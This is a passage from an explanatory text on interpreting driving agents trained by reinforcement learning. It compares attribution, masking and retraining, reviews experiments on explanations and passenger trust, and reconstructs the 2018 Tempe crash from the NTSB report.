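φ(B) = ½ [(80 − 40) + (100 − 90)] = 25

φ(L) = 0

The engineer here retrains a model on every subset of features, which Beechey and colleagues describe as the original way to approximate Shapley values in machine learning.

The interaction between D and B measures how much the contribution of one changes when the other is available:

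interaction(D, B) = 100 − 90 − 80 + 40 = −30

Distance adds 50 points for an agent without the brake light but only 20 for an agent with it, so the interaction is −30. A negative interaction means that the features are partial substitutes. If either feature alone were enough for a return of 100, the interaction would be −60, and removing one would not lower the return. A positive interaction means that each feature is more useful when the agent also has the other. For example, a car may need both the gap and the closing speed to decide when to brake.

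When only two features matter, the Shapley value of each is its removal loss minus half the interaction. Here the interaction is −30, so both Shapley values are 15 higher than the removal losses and the ranking stays the same. With a third relevant feature, the rankings can differ. Suppose the car has a second distance sensor that always gives the same reading as the first. The removal loss is now 0 for either sensor and still 10 for the brake light, so only the brake light appears to matter. But all three features have a Shapley value of 20. An engineer using only removal losses might discard both distance sensors, and the next agent would earn 20 fewer points.

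### The same features in one trained agent

The engineer now takes one agent that trained with all three features and earns 100, and masks each feature in turn:

| Feature | Loss after retraining | Shapley value from retraining | Loss from masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (D) | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Brake light (B) | 10 | 25 | 45 |
| Lane number (L) | 0 | 0 | 15 |

This agent relies most on the brake light, even though the light is easier to replace than the distance. The agent earns 55 with the brake light masked, while a new agent trained without the light earns 90. Both agents receive the distance, so the original must be using it poorly. Perhaps it learned to brake whenever the light came on and rarely needed the distance during training.

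The loss of 45 is the relevant one for this car, while the loss of 10 helps the engineer decide whether the next model needs a brake light detector. To make this car safer, the engineer could continue its training with the brake light hidden some of the time. The retrained agents reached a return of 90 without seeing the brake light.

The lane number is more puzzling, because masking it lowers performance by 15 points although no agent needs it. The network may have learned a slightly different braking habit for each lane. Each habit might work well by itself, but a false lane number could make the agent switch between them at a bad moment. The drop could also come from the placeholder. If the engineer replaced the lane number with 0 on a road with lanes 1 to 4, the network received a value it had never encountered. Repeating the test with real lane numbers from other moments would help separate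 these explanations.

Retraining alone would not have revealed the problem with the lane number, because it tests different agents. If the engineer had used only masking, they might have kept a lane detector that the next car doesn't need.

The Shapley values in the table also describe what newly trained agents gain from each feature, not how this agent uses it. SHAP scores for this agent's actions would be closer to the masking results, since both methods test the same network. The scores could still differ from the masking losses, because a feature can change many actions without affecting the return.

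### Four combinations of reliance and replaceability

The masking loss and the retraining loss can each be high or low, which gives four cases, and each case needs a different next test. What counts as a high loss depends on the decision at hand.

| Loss from masking | Loss after retraining | Possible causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The task needs the feature and the agent uses it, or training without it missed a good policy | Train a student without the feature to copy the agent |
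| High | Low | A proxy can replace the feature, the agent has learned an unnecessary habit, or the placeholder was unrealistic | Try another placeholder, then change the feature and its likely proxy separately in the simulator |
| Low | High | The feature helped the agent learn but is no longer needed, the test drives lacked the situations where it matters, or the retraining loss is due to chance | Add training runs, mask the feature in critical scenes, then train a student without it |
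| Low | Low | The feature is irrelevant, or another feature covers for it in both tests | Remove the whole group of related features at once |

In the example, distance belongs in the first row, and the brake light and lane number belong in the second. The third row is the easiest to misread, because a high retraining loss looks like proof that a driver needs the feature. Agents in Terpin and D'Andrea's water channel needed the flow measurements for learning but hardly for acting, so those measurements could belong in the third row.

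Chance can put a feature in the wrong row. If returns had a standard deviation of 8 points between training runs, and the engineer trained five agents per condition, each retraining loss would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 12 points. The true loss for the brake light, measured at 10, could therefore be zero, while the loss of 20 for distance would be distinguishable from noise. The interaction combines four averages, so its margin of error would be about 15 points, and the measured value of −30 would be clearly negative.

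Masking results for one agent also may not apply to another agent trained on the same task, because the two may rely on different features. *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied SHAP to several agents that managed a simulated climate and economy. The results were somewhat similar for agents of the same type but differed greatly between types. One actor-critic method gave high importance to low values of a variable and low importance to high values, while another did the opposite. A manufacturer that retrains its driving software therefore needs to repeat the masking tests, even if the task and sensors stay the same.

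### How well the rankings agree in published studies

Few published studies seem to have applied attribution and ablation to the same agent. The clearest examples come from robotics, network security and data analysis, so they are only indirect evidence about driving.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, found the closest agreement. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to trot, bound and get up from its back. The robot observed 64 numbers of nine types, including joint positions, body orientation and foot contact. They ranked the types with integrated gradients, then trained new agents on only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked types. The highest-ranked group contained two to four types, depending on the skill, and accounted for about 80 percent of total importance.

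| Skill | Trained with the highest-ranked types | Trained with the five lowest-ranked types |
|---|---|---|
| Getting up | 94.7% of full performance | Similar performance in a selected agent, but training succeeded much less often |
| Trotting | 99.1% of full performance | 11.7% of full forward speed |
| Bounding | 93.7% of full performance | 5.9% of full forward speed |

For trotting and bounding, attribution separated the inputs the robot needed from those it could do without. However, the agents with only the highest-ranked inputs began their training runs in poses chosen to help them learn, while the agents with all the inputs began in random poses. The chosen poses may have made up for some of the missing information, so comparing the two groups' performance doesn't isolate the effect of removing inputs.

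In the getting-up task, the highest-ranked features mainly made learning more reliable. This may be because the low-ranked inputs included foot positions, which a robot can calculate from its joint positions, so the foot positions could have served as a proxy for the joint positions.

Foot contact may also rank low because the trotting and bounding agents could instead use a clock signal that marked their place in each stride. Yu and colleagues suggest this explanation because they found that the signal correlated with foot contact. The signal was more important than any of the nine types, but they left it out of the ranking. They also expect foot contact to matter more on soft or muddy ground, which their robot never walked on.

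Foley, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, found that SHAP, an attribution method, and ablation only partly agreed. They trained three agents to defend a simulated computer network and examined three kinds of information: which computers an attacker had gained access to, which it had scanned, and whether the agent's last action had succeeded. SHAP ranked access first for all three agents. Ablation also ranked access first for two of them, and without that information the average reward of one fell from about −18 to −781. Removing the scan information hurt the third agent's performance most.

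Agreement on the top feature for two of the three agents is weak evidence, because there were only three features to rank, and only two for the agent that didn't use information about its last action. Random rankings would agree on the top feature for at least two of the agents about a third of the time.

SHAP and ablation could disagree here because a feature that changes only a few actions can still change the reward a lot. Averages can also hide large drops in reward. Losing the scan information usually had little effect on one agent, but its reward fell as low as −812. Foley and colleagues don't say whether they masked the information or retrained the agents without it, so it is unclear whether the drops in reward measure how much the agents relied on the information or how well other features could replace it.

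*Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (Saleem, Raza and Williams, 2026) gives an example of an input that has a high attribution score but can be left out of training with little loss in performance. The agent changes a data record, such as a credit application, one feature at a time until a classifier's prediction flips. The paper compares agents trained with and without the classifier's current prediction as an input, using seven datasets and ten training runs for each condition.

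SHAP ranked the prediction first on five datasets and among the top three on the other two. LIME ranked it first on four and outside the top five on two. Both methods ranked it first on only two datasets, so even two attribution methods can rank features differently for the same agent.

Without the prediction, the share of records that the agent flipped was 1 to 8 percentage points lower. The difference was smallest on a forest cover dataset, where the share fell from 100 to 99 percent even though the prediction's SHAP importance was well above that of any other feature. The agent already observes the features that the classifier uses to calculate its prediction, so it could in principle learn to infer the prediction from them, and receiving it directly mainly saves the agent from having to do so.

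The loss also looked small because it was measured by success rate, and an agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time has almost no room to improve. On the forest data, the agents with the prediction also changed the records less, with an average distance from the original of 0.184 compared with 0.208 for those without it, and they earned more reward during training.

Veronese and colleagues also counted how often each kind of statement appeared in the rules they extracted from the warehouse robots. The ranking largely matched that of their random replacement test, and the other robot's position ranked low in both. This agreement partly follows from the method, since changing a statement can only affect the rules that contain it. The measures agreed less well in the game with a landmark, where the opposing agent's position stood out in the rules but not in the replacement test.

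### An order of work

These studies support using attribution to shortlist features, but not to decide which of the top-ranked features matters most. Yu and colleagues also point out that attribution requires only one successful training session, whereas ablation studies that retrain agents require many.

*Explainable AI-aided Feature Selection and Model Reduction for DRL-based V2X Resource Allocation* combines attribution, masking and retraining in one procedure. Its agents choose radio channels and transmission power for communication between vehicles. The procedure ranks features by the average size of their SHAP scores across many situations and all the agents. It then masks more and more features, starting with the lowest-ranked, until the average reward changes by more than a set limit of between 1 and 10 percent. It discards the features it could mask without exceeding this limit and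 trains new agents on the rest. With eight pairs of vehicles, the new agents used about 28 percent fewer features, took about 11 percent less time to train and achieved about 97 percent of the original data rate.

Masking features in growing groups is a good way to detect substitutes, because a loss appears once both are hidden. But the procedure replaces each masked feature with its variance, which can be far from any real value. In the earlier example, the gaps of 8, 14, 25 and 45 metres have a variance of 198.5, so the agent would receive a gap of nearly 200 metres. The test also uses stored observations, so an engineer working on a car would have to repeat it in closed loop.

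The 97 percent result doesn't by itself show that the SHAP ranking was useful, since removing a random 28 percent of the features might have reduced performance just as little. Training a few agents without randomly chosen features would settle this, much as ROAR compares its rankings with random pixels.

For the car with three features, the engineer would start by calculating SHAP scores on recorded drives that include emergency stops. The scores might suggest that the car brakes mainly in response to the brake light and that the lane number also affects its braking. She would treat both as hypotheses. She would also keep the distance on her list of features to test, whatever its score, because it matters for safety and may be a substitute for the brake light. On a car with more features, she would add a few low-scoring ones at random to find out how often attribution misses a feature that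 affects the car's decisions.

She then masks each feature on the list, and the distance and brake light together, using realistic replacements and running the car in closed loop. She checks the result in two scenes that could occur on a road. In one, the car ahead slows down with a broken brake light. In the other, its brake light comes on while it keeps its speed. If the agent hits the car in the first scene and brakes needlessly in the second, it depends on the light itself. To test the lane number, she moves the same traffic scene into another lane and checks whether the agent brakes differently.

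Retraining comes last, and only for features where a decision depends on whether other features can replace them. To find out whether the next car needs a distance sensor, a brake light detector or both, the engineer needs five training runs in each of four conditions. If each run took 112 hours of GPU time, as for DriveMLP, the 20 runs would take 2,240 hours, half of what all eight combinations of the three features would take. An investigator who only wants to know why this car crashed can skip retraining.

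## Experiments with people: understanding agents and trusting automated cars

An engineer can find out what an automated car's decisions depend on by masking features and rearranging traffic in a simulator. A passenger has only the car's behaviour, whatever it displays or announces, and what she has heard about it. To test whether explanations help people in her position, researchers show explanations to volunteers, then measure what the volunteers understand and how much they trust the agent.

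### Calibrated trust

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a standard reference on how people come to rely on machines, calls trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. According to *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018), people who trust a robot too little interfere with it needlessly, while those who trust it too much expect it to handle situations it can't.

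Trust can be right on average and still badly wrong in the situation at hand. Suppose a car completes 99.9 percent of its trips on dry roads without a serious mistake, but only 90 percent of its trips on ice, and 2 percent of all trips are on ice. Its overall success rate is

0.98 × 0.999 + 0.02 × 0.9 ≈ 0.997

A passenger who expects 3 failures per 1,000 trips in all conditions will underestimate the risk on icy roads, where the true number is 100 per 1,000. Her trust is calibrated only if she trusts the car less when the road is icy.

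Lee and See distinguish performance, process and purpose as bases for trust. A passenger might trust a car because it has driven her safely for a year (performance), because she knows how it decides when to brake (process), or because its maker designed it for motorways and she is on one (purpose). Crash statistics are evidence about performance, while an explanation of which features affect the car's decisions is evidence about process.

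Measuring trust is difficult, partly because people can easily confuse it with comfort. In *TRUCE-AV*, Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025) treat trust as a willingness to rely on the car and comfort as a feeling of well-being. They list three ways to measure either one, each with a weakness: questionnaires miss changes from moment to moment, heart rate and similar signals vary between individuals, and behaviour such as grabbing the wheel may reflect confusion as well as distrust. In their experiment, 31 people sat through two automated drives in a simulator. They rated their trust after events such as a truck overtaking, and pressed a lever throughout to show discomfort.

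After the drives, the participants scored an average of 3.73 out of 5 on a scale of trust in the system. That score alone is not enough to tell whether they trusted the car too much or too little, because that depends on how often the car would have failed. An experiment on calibration has to compare agents or situations that differ in reliability and check whether people trust the more reliable ones more.

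### Does well-founded trust require understanding?

Much of the research on explaining driving agents is based on the assumptions that nobody can test a car in every situation it will encounter, that a car that does well in tests may be relying on a correlation that later fails, and that someone who knows what the car's decisions depend on can predict when that will happen. If so, understanding the car should help people judge how much to trust it.

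One objection is that people reasonably rely on many things they don't understand. Few passengers know how a lift's brakes work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists discovered how it relieves pain.

The objection to the premise about testing has some force, because a test can be informative without covering every situation. If a car crashes on a share p of its trips, the chance of n trips without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives roughly p = 3/n. After 3,000 trips without a crash, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that the car crashes on fewer than 1 trip in 1,000, even if she knows nothing about its policy.

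This calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of future trips, which is often untrue in simulation. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reports that popular simulators move the other vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded drives, and don't capture how much real drivers vary and react to one another. Even a fair sample reveals little about rare situations. If roadworks without cones occur on 1 trip in 10,000, 3,000 test trips have a 74 percent chance of including none. Good test results can justify trust in ordinary conditions, but not in conditions missing from the tests.

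Experiments have confirmed that a car can drive well by relying on the wrong correlation. The PlanT 2.0 planner steered around roadworks correctly, but when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones, it drove at the warning sign. Other machines, such as lifts, can also have hidden weaknesses, but lift passengers rely on engineers who know how the brakes work and can calculate when they would fail. The engineers who train a driving policy don't have this knowledge unless they investigate the policy. This suggests that understanding matters most for engineers and regulators, and that passengers could reasonably rely on their understanding.

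Aspirin is a harder case because for decades nobody understood how it worked. Its track record was still a good guide, since the drug stayed the same and human bodies hardly change. But a manufacturer can retrain its driving software at any time. Even if the new agent earns the same return, it may rely on different features, so part of the old record may no longer apply.

People trust taxi drivers without knowing how the brain works. A passenger can guess what a human driver will find difficult, such as fog, because she would find it difficult too. Such guesses are unreliable for an automated car whose planner handles ordinary roadworks but drives towards a clearly visible sign.

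Experiments with people can test the premise that understanding an agent helps people predict its failures. The premise seems plausible for the cones, since anyone who knew about the fixed response would expect trouble at roadworks that looked different. But the explanation has to be faithful, and the person has to draw the right conclusion from it. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a score can easily mislead even an expert who asks what would happen if a feature changed.

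Huang and colleagues leave open the related question of whether people should trust a policy that performs very well but treats the wrong moments as important. They suspect that people should not, because the policy probably hasn't learned the task properly and will fail in unfamiliar situations. Someone who relies only on performance would trust it.

### Describing an agent and predicting its actions

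In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether explanations help people describe an agent and predict what it will do. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of the four quarters of a map at each of 14 decision points. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage.

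The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, and one saw both. The bars came from reward decomposition and showed how much of each of six kinds of reward the agent expected from each action. To make the maps, a program altered one property of an object, for example by turning an ally into an enemy or changing the object's health by 30 percent, and measured how much each bar changed.

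At every decision point, participants first predicted which object the agent would attack and then saw its choice and their group's explanation. An explanation could therefore help only with later predictions, by teaching people something general about the agent. At the end, participants described in their own words how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions on four basic ideas worth 25 percent each, adding a little for finer points and deducting for errors.

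The group that saw both explanations described the agent better than the group that saw neither. If the explanations made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 5 times in 1,000 (p = 0.005). Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The effect of saliency maps was weaker and missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.086).

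The predictions showed no such general benefit, and no group improved over time. At four of the 14 decision points, at least 75 percent of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to help. Where the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, no group did better than guessing among the four options. At one of these points, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong, apparently because they didn't realise how much the agent's own health affected its choice.

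At three other decision points, people who had seen both explanations made the worst predictions and people who had seen none made the best. One participant without explanations correctly predicted an attack on the enemy with the lowest health, while others tried to weigh everything the maps and bars had shown them. Seeing both explanations also added more time than the sum of what maps and bars each added alone. People who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, even though everyone had at least eight minutes per decision and a passenger in a moving car would have only seconds.

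Describing an agent well evidently differs from predicting what it will do. Someone can correctly explain that the agent maximises its future score and still not know which of four targets will bring the most points. Anderson and colleagues also found that averaging over all decision points hid large differences between those points, because an explanation that helped people in one situation could hinder them in another.

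Iyer and colleagues showed people their object saliency maps of Ms Pac-Man and asked them to judge whether a map matched a clip of the game, explain why Ms Pac-Man had moved as she did, and predict her next move. The participants could match the maps to the clips, but this only shows that the maps depict the scene recognisably. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, review this experiment and Anderson and colleagues', and conclude that saliency maps gave no clear advantage for predicting actions in either. They add that saliency maps did help people predict the output of image classifiers in two other studies, but that these people were still right only about 60 percent of the time.

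Verbal explanations seem to have worked better in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Like other methods based on counterfactual sequences, the paper's method answers questions such as "why didn't the robot go up?" by comparing the agent's route with one the user suggests. In one example, the robot takes a detour because the shorter route passes close to a flight of stairs. A user who learns this can block off the stairs if she wants the robot to take the shorter route.

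To compare the routes, the method trains an extra network for each source of reward c, such as the goal or the stairs. Each network learns how strongly its source affects an action a in a state s:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward or penalty from that source, and the other symbols mean the same as in the Q-learning formula. With a penalty of −1 for falling down the stairs and γ = 0.9, a step onto the stairs has an influence of 1, the step before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81.

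In two experiments, people given these explanations predicted the agent's actions better than people given other standard kinds of explanation. This doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful. Because of the maximum in the formula, the network for the stairs measures how easily the agent could reach them, not how much penalty it expects. A well-trained robot that never falls expects no penalty even one step from the stairs, so it may have avoided the route for some other reason. Alabdulkarim and colleagues consider their method highly faithful because the networks learn only from the agent's own experience. But an explanation could name the wrong reason in a particular case and still help people predict what the robot will do, because a robot that has learned to avoid stairs usually will.

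In their 2026 study of ReShap, Qian and colleagues instead tested whether people could use the decision tree that copies their Ms Pac-Man agent. They gave 50 people the tree and the values of some features, and asked which action the tree would choose. Each person answered four questions and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. People could answer correctly by following the branches without knowing anything about the game, and the questions were about the tree rather than the original agent.

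The questions also don't seem to match the published tree. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, but the tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. The paper describes no comparison group, so the trust ratings can't show whether the tree made people trust the agent more, or whether they should. One part of the paper describes a task in which people watch clips of the original agent and its copy and rate both, which would allow a comparison, but the account of the experiment mentions only the rating of the tree.

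### Spotting an agent's faults

People may not need to predict every action if they can tell when an agent has learned something wrong. Anderson and colleagues' agent had such a fault, which they call paranoia. It predicted heavy penalties for harming allies, even from actions that attacked enemies. Yet the trained agent never seemed to attack an ally unless it had no other choice.

The fault came from the training algorithm, SARSA. Unlike Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action, SARSA bases each new estimate on the action the agent actually takes next, which is sometimes random during training. The agent therefore learned to expect harm from its own random attacks on allies. These attacks stopped after training, but the value estimates still included them.

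Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen reward bars. If half of the participants saw the bars, the chance that all eight would come from that half by luck is 1 in 256. The evidence is somewhat weaker than those odds, because the researchers picked four especially interesting differences from the 18 ideas they had looked for in the descriptions. The participant with the best description noticed that the agent put a positive value on its own destruction, because it expected to harm its allies if it survived.

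This result gives some support to the argument from understanding, because the bars revealed a fault that was hard to see in the agent's behaviour. But most people who saw the bars still missed the fault. The bars would also help an engineer more than a passenger, who can't change the training algorithm.

Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, for instance by attacking recklessly. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, 10 had seen maps. This is weak evidence, because about half of all participants saw maps, so a split at least this uneven in favour of maps would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time.

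Huber and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two Pac-Man agents and to describe an agent's strategy. Everyone watched clips. Some saw important moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, while others saw moments selected by how likely they were to occur in play. Half of the conditions also included saliency maps. The maps came from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the neurons of the layer before, then divides each neuron's share in the same way until it reaches the pixels. The shares in every layer add up to the output:

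f(x) = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

People who saw the important moments did better at both tasks and were more satisfied. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, although it helped people identify some of the information the agent used. The choice of moments evidently matters more for judging an agent than the addition of saliency maps. This makes sense when people are comparing two agents, because competent agents look alike when nothing is at stake.

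Huang and colleagues select moments in a similar way. A state is critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

max q(s, a) − average of q(s, a) > t

where t is a threshold that the researcher chooses. HIGHLIGHTS compares the best action with the worst. For the car with two junctions, the first junction scores 8 − 8 = 0 and the second scores 9 − 4 = 5, so only the second is critical if t is 3.

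In the researchers' first experiment, 72 people learned about an agent that plays Pong. One group heard only that it won 95 percent of its games. The other five groups each saw a set of supposedly critical states that the researchers had put together by hand. One set was correct. Two included a harmless state that the agent treated as critical, in a milder and a stronger version. One left out a critical state, and one showed the agent moving the wrong way.

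People who saw the wrong move trusted the player less, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help than people who saw the correct set (p < 0.0001 for each). The missing moment and the harmless ones did not significantly lower these ratings. The result for the missing moment is worrying for driving because critical states, like HIGHLIGHTS clips, can omit dangers that the agent doesn't recognise. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car that treats stopping for pedestrians as critical on a crossing but not elsewhere. A passenger who looks at the car's critical states would have to notice that none of them shows a pedestrian away from a crossing.

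Even among the people who saw the correct set, almost half said they would take control in a critical moment, although they had watched the player handle a similar one. The experiment averaged only 12 people per group, so it could also have missed moderate differences between the sets.

### Deciding when to take over a car

Huang and colleagues' second experiment comes closest to testing calibrated trust in a driving agent. They trained two neural-network policies to steer a car past slower traffic in a simulator. Policy A trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 time steps, while policy B trained for 3,000 and crashed once every 640. Some of these crashes were unavoidable because the agent could steer but not brake. The main difference was that policy B failed in a few simple traffic situations that policy A had learned to handle.

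The researchers recorded 10,000 time steps of each trained policy and kept the 1,000 most critical. They sorted these into ten groups of similar states and showed people the most critical state from each group. Two of policy B's ten states were clearly not critical, and the others tended to be simpler than policy A's, which suggested that policy B had learned less.

Sixty people took part, in three groups. The first saw each policy's critical states, the second saw a minute of each policy's driving, and the third saw each policy in randomly chosen states. All three groups then looked at nine traffic situations, seven of them critical, and rated how likely they would be to take control from each policy.

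| What people saw | More likely to take control from policy B than from policy A? | Significant difference in trust ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| Critical states | Yes (p = 0.001) | No, but the ratings tended to favour A |
| One minute of driving | Not significantly | No, with a less consistent tendency towards A |
| Random states | Not significantly | No, and the ratings were similar |

The critical states helped people distinguish the two policies when deciding whether to intervene, although their stated trust did not differ significantly. Researchers who only asked people how much they trusted the car would have missed this effect.

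The experiment shows that people intervened more with the worse policy, but not that they intervened at the right moments. The statistical test combines all seven critical situations, and policy B failed in at least two of them. People with well-calibrated trust would take control from policy B in the situations where it failed and not in those it could handle. People who were slightly more suspicious of policy B in every situation would produce the same overall result.

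People who saw the critical states were also less likely than the other two groups to take control from either policy. This seems justified for policy A. But it also means that people trusted policy B, which had known failures, more after seeing its critical states than after watching it drive for a minute. Showing critical states can thus help people tell a better policy from a worse one and still make them too willing to rely on the worse one.

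Participants made all of these decisions by rating still situations, without time pressure. A passenger in a real car would have to notice the danger, remember what the policy had treated as critical, and act within a few seconds.

### What cars tell the people inside

In most driving studies, researchers write the messages themselves. This lets them control the wording and timing exactly, but the messages don't come from a trained agent's policy. Of the driving experiments described here, only Huang and colleagues' used explanations computed from trained policies.

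In 2015, Koo and colleagues tested messages in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Some drivers heard how the car was acting, as in "the car is braking", and others heard why, as in "obstacle ahead". Those who heard only "how" messages drove poorly. Drivers preferred the "why" messages and drove better with them. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings, so choosing messages by drivers' preferences would have ruled out the safest option.

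Du and colleagues (2019) varied the timing of explanations in a driving simulator. The 32 participants experienced automated driving under four conditions: no explanation, an explanation before the car acted, an explanation after it acted, and the option to approve or reject the action. Explanations before the action were associated with higher trust and a stronger preference for the car, but made no difference to anxiety or mental workload. The experiment measured how people felt about the car, not whether they could tell when it would make a mistake, so it doesn't show whether the extra trust was well-founded.

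Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people simulated drives in which the car's explanation was sometimes wrong. Wrong explanations lowered all four of the study's measures, which the dissertation *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes as comfort in relying on the car, preference for relying on it over taking control, satisfaction with the explanation, and confidence in the car's driving ability. The effect was greater when the error was more serious or the situation was potentially more harmful.

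The drop in confidence surprised Kaufman and Kirsh because the driving was identical. Whether people were wrong to lose confidence depends on how the explanation was produced. Suppose a car stops at a red light but announces that it is stopping for a pedestrian who isn't there. If the announcement reflects what the policy responded to, the car stopped for a bad reason and might drive through the next red light, so the passenger is right to trust it less. If a separate program produced the announcement without access to the policy, the error is evidence of a fault in that program, not in the driving.

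The same reasoning applies to explanations that sound correct. A program that always names the most obvious reason for braking would be right most of the time and would probably make passengers more confident. If the program has no connection to the policy, that confidence has no basis and will stay high even when the policy has learned to brake for the wrong reason. A scripted experiment can show that people respond to explanations, but not whether they respond appropriately, because there is no policy for the explanations to describe faithfully.

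In Kaufman and Kirsh's experiment, people who already trusted automated cars, or knew more about them, also gave higher ratings. Harder driving and greater potential harm affected the ratings directly and changed how much an error mattered. Kaufman and Kirsh recommend adapting explanations to the situation and the passenger. But an explanation adapted to a nervous passenger could reassure her when she has good reason to be nervous.

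In *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues (2025) varied how much information the dashboard showed. They first held a small workshop in which people designed their own displays. This produced one minimal design, similar to a satellite navigation screen, and one that showed everything the car was processing and what it would do next. The researchers then tested both designs online with 206 licensed drivers.

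Each participant went through two illustrated stories. In one, another car cuts in dangerously on a busy motorway. In the other, the automated car slows to 20 kilometres per hour on an empty street for no visible reason, and a school then comes into view from behind some trees. At three points in each story, participants chose what they would do, from checking their phone to taking over the driving. They also rated their confidence, their comfort and their trust in the car.

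Tanevska and colleagues used the answers to model a human driver as a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from one state to another. The probabilities differed significantly with the amount of information, the story and the participants' demographic background, so information on a dashboard can change what people say they would do. Whether that change is an improvement depends on whether the car is acting correctly. In the school story, the car has a good reason to slow down, so leaving it in control is the better choice. A matching story in which the car slows down by mistake would test whether the fuller display helps people distinguish the two situations or only makes them more willing to leave the car in control.

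### Trust without explanations

People can also learn to predict a car by encountering it repeatedly. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* with 30 people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. An automated car repeatedly tried to merge into the participant's lane and gave no explanations. It used a planner that simulates possible courses of action and estimates how each would affect the human driver's beliefs, rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

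Each participant experienced 20 merges with each of three versions of the controller. One behaved predictably and signalled that it would give way. Another kept the driver uncertain so that she would be more cautious and let it in. The third switched between these behaviours, becoming unpredictable if it had succeeded in fewer than three of the last five merges or if the driver seemed to expect it to yield. Participants rated statements from 1 to 7, and the table gives the median ratings.

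| Controller | "I trusted this AV to behave safely" | Felt comfortable | Felt tense or uneasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Switching | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unpredictable | 2 | 2 | 5 |

People trusted the predictable car most, even though they had no information about how it worked. This supports the objection that trust doesn't require an explanation, at least where people see the same behaviour many times. The objection is weaker for rare situations, because people can't learn from repetition how a car will behave in a situation that hasn't happened yet.

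The drivers also took advantage of the predictable car. Over the 20 merges, they increasingly kept going and left it unable to change lane. The switching car was significantly better at preventing this, and about as good as the unpredictable one. A manufacturer may therefore face a conflict between making a car easy to understand and making it effective in traffic. If an explanation revealed that a car will always give way, other drivers who learned of this could exploit it in the same way.

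The ratings don't show whether the trust matched the cars' actual safety. All three versions had the same constraint against risky manoeuvres, and Mun and colleagues compare how far the human drivers advanced, not how often the cars came close to colliding. The three versions may have been equally safe, in which case the differences in trust had no basis in safety.

It is also unclear whether people valued the car's predictability or its courtesy, because the predictable car also gave way. Testing people with a predictable but assertive car would separate the two, but Mun and colleagues tried such a car only in simulation. The simulated drivers advanced about as far as they did against the predictable, yielding car, but nobody knows whether human drivers would trust the assertive one.

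## Records from automated cars on public roads

An automated car on a public road keeps a log, a time-stamped record of its sensor readings and what its software calculates from them. Many of these cars use separate programs to detect objects, classify them, predict their movements and plan the car's path, and the log stores the output of each. An investigator can follow a crash through these stages and find the first one that went wrong. The log covers only what happened, so the investigator needs a calculation or a simulation to find out whether a different prediction would have prevented the crash.

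### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's log:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement | Car's response |
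|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
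| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software failed to predict her path across the road. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions every time it reclassified the object. Without them, it couldn't calculate how fast she was moving sideways. When a classification lasted long enough for new positions to accumulate, the software treated her as travelling along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's test drivers encountered them routinely.

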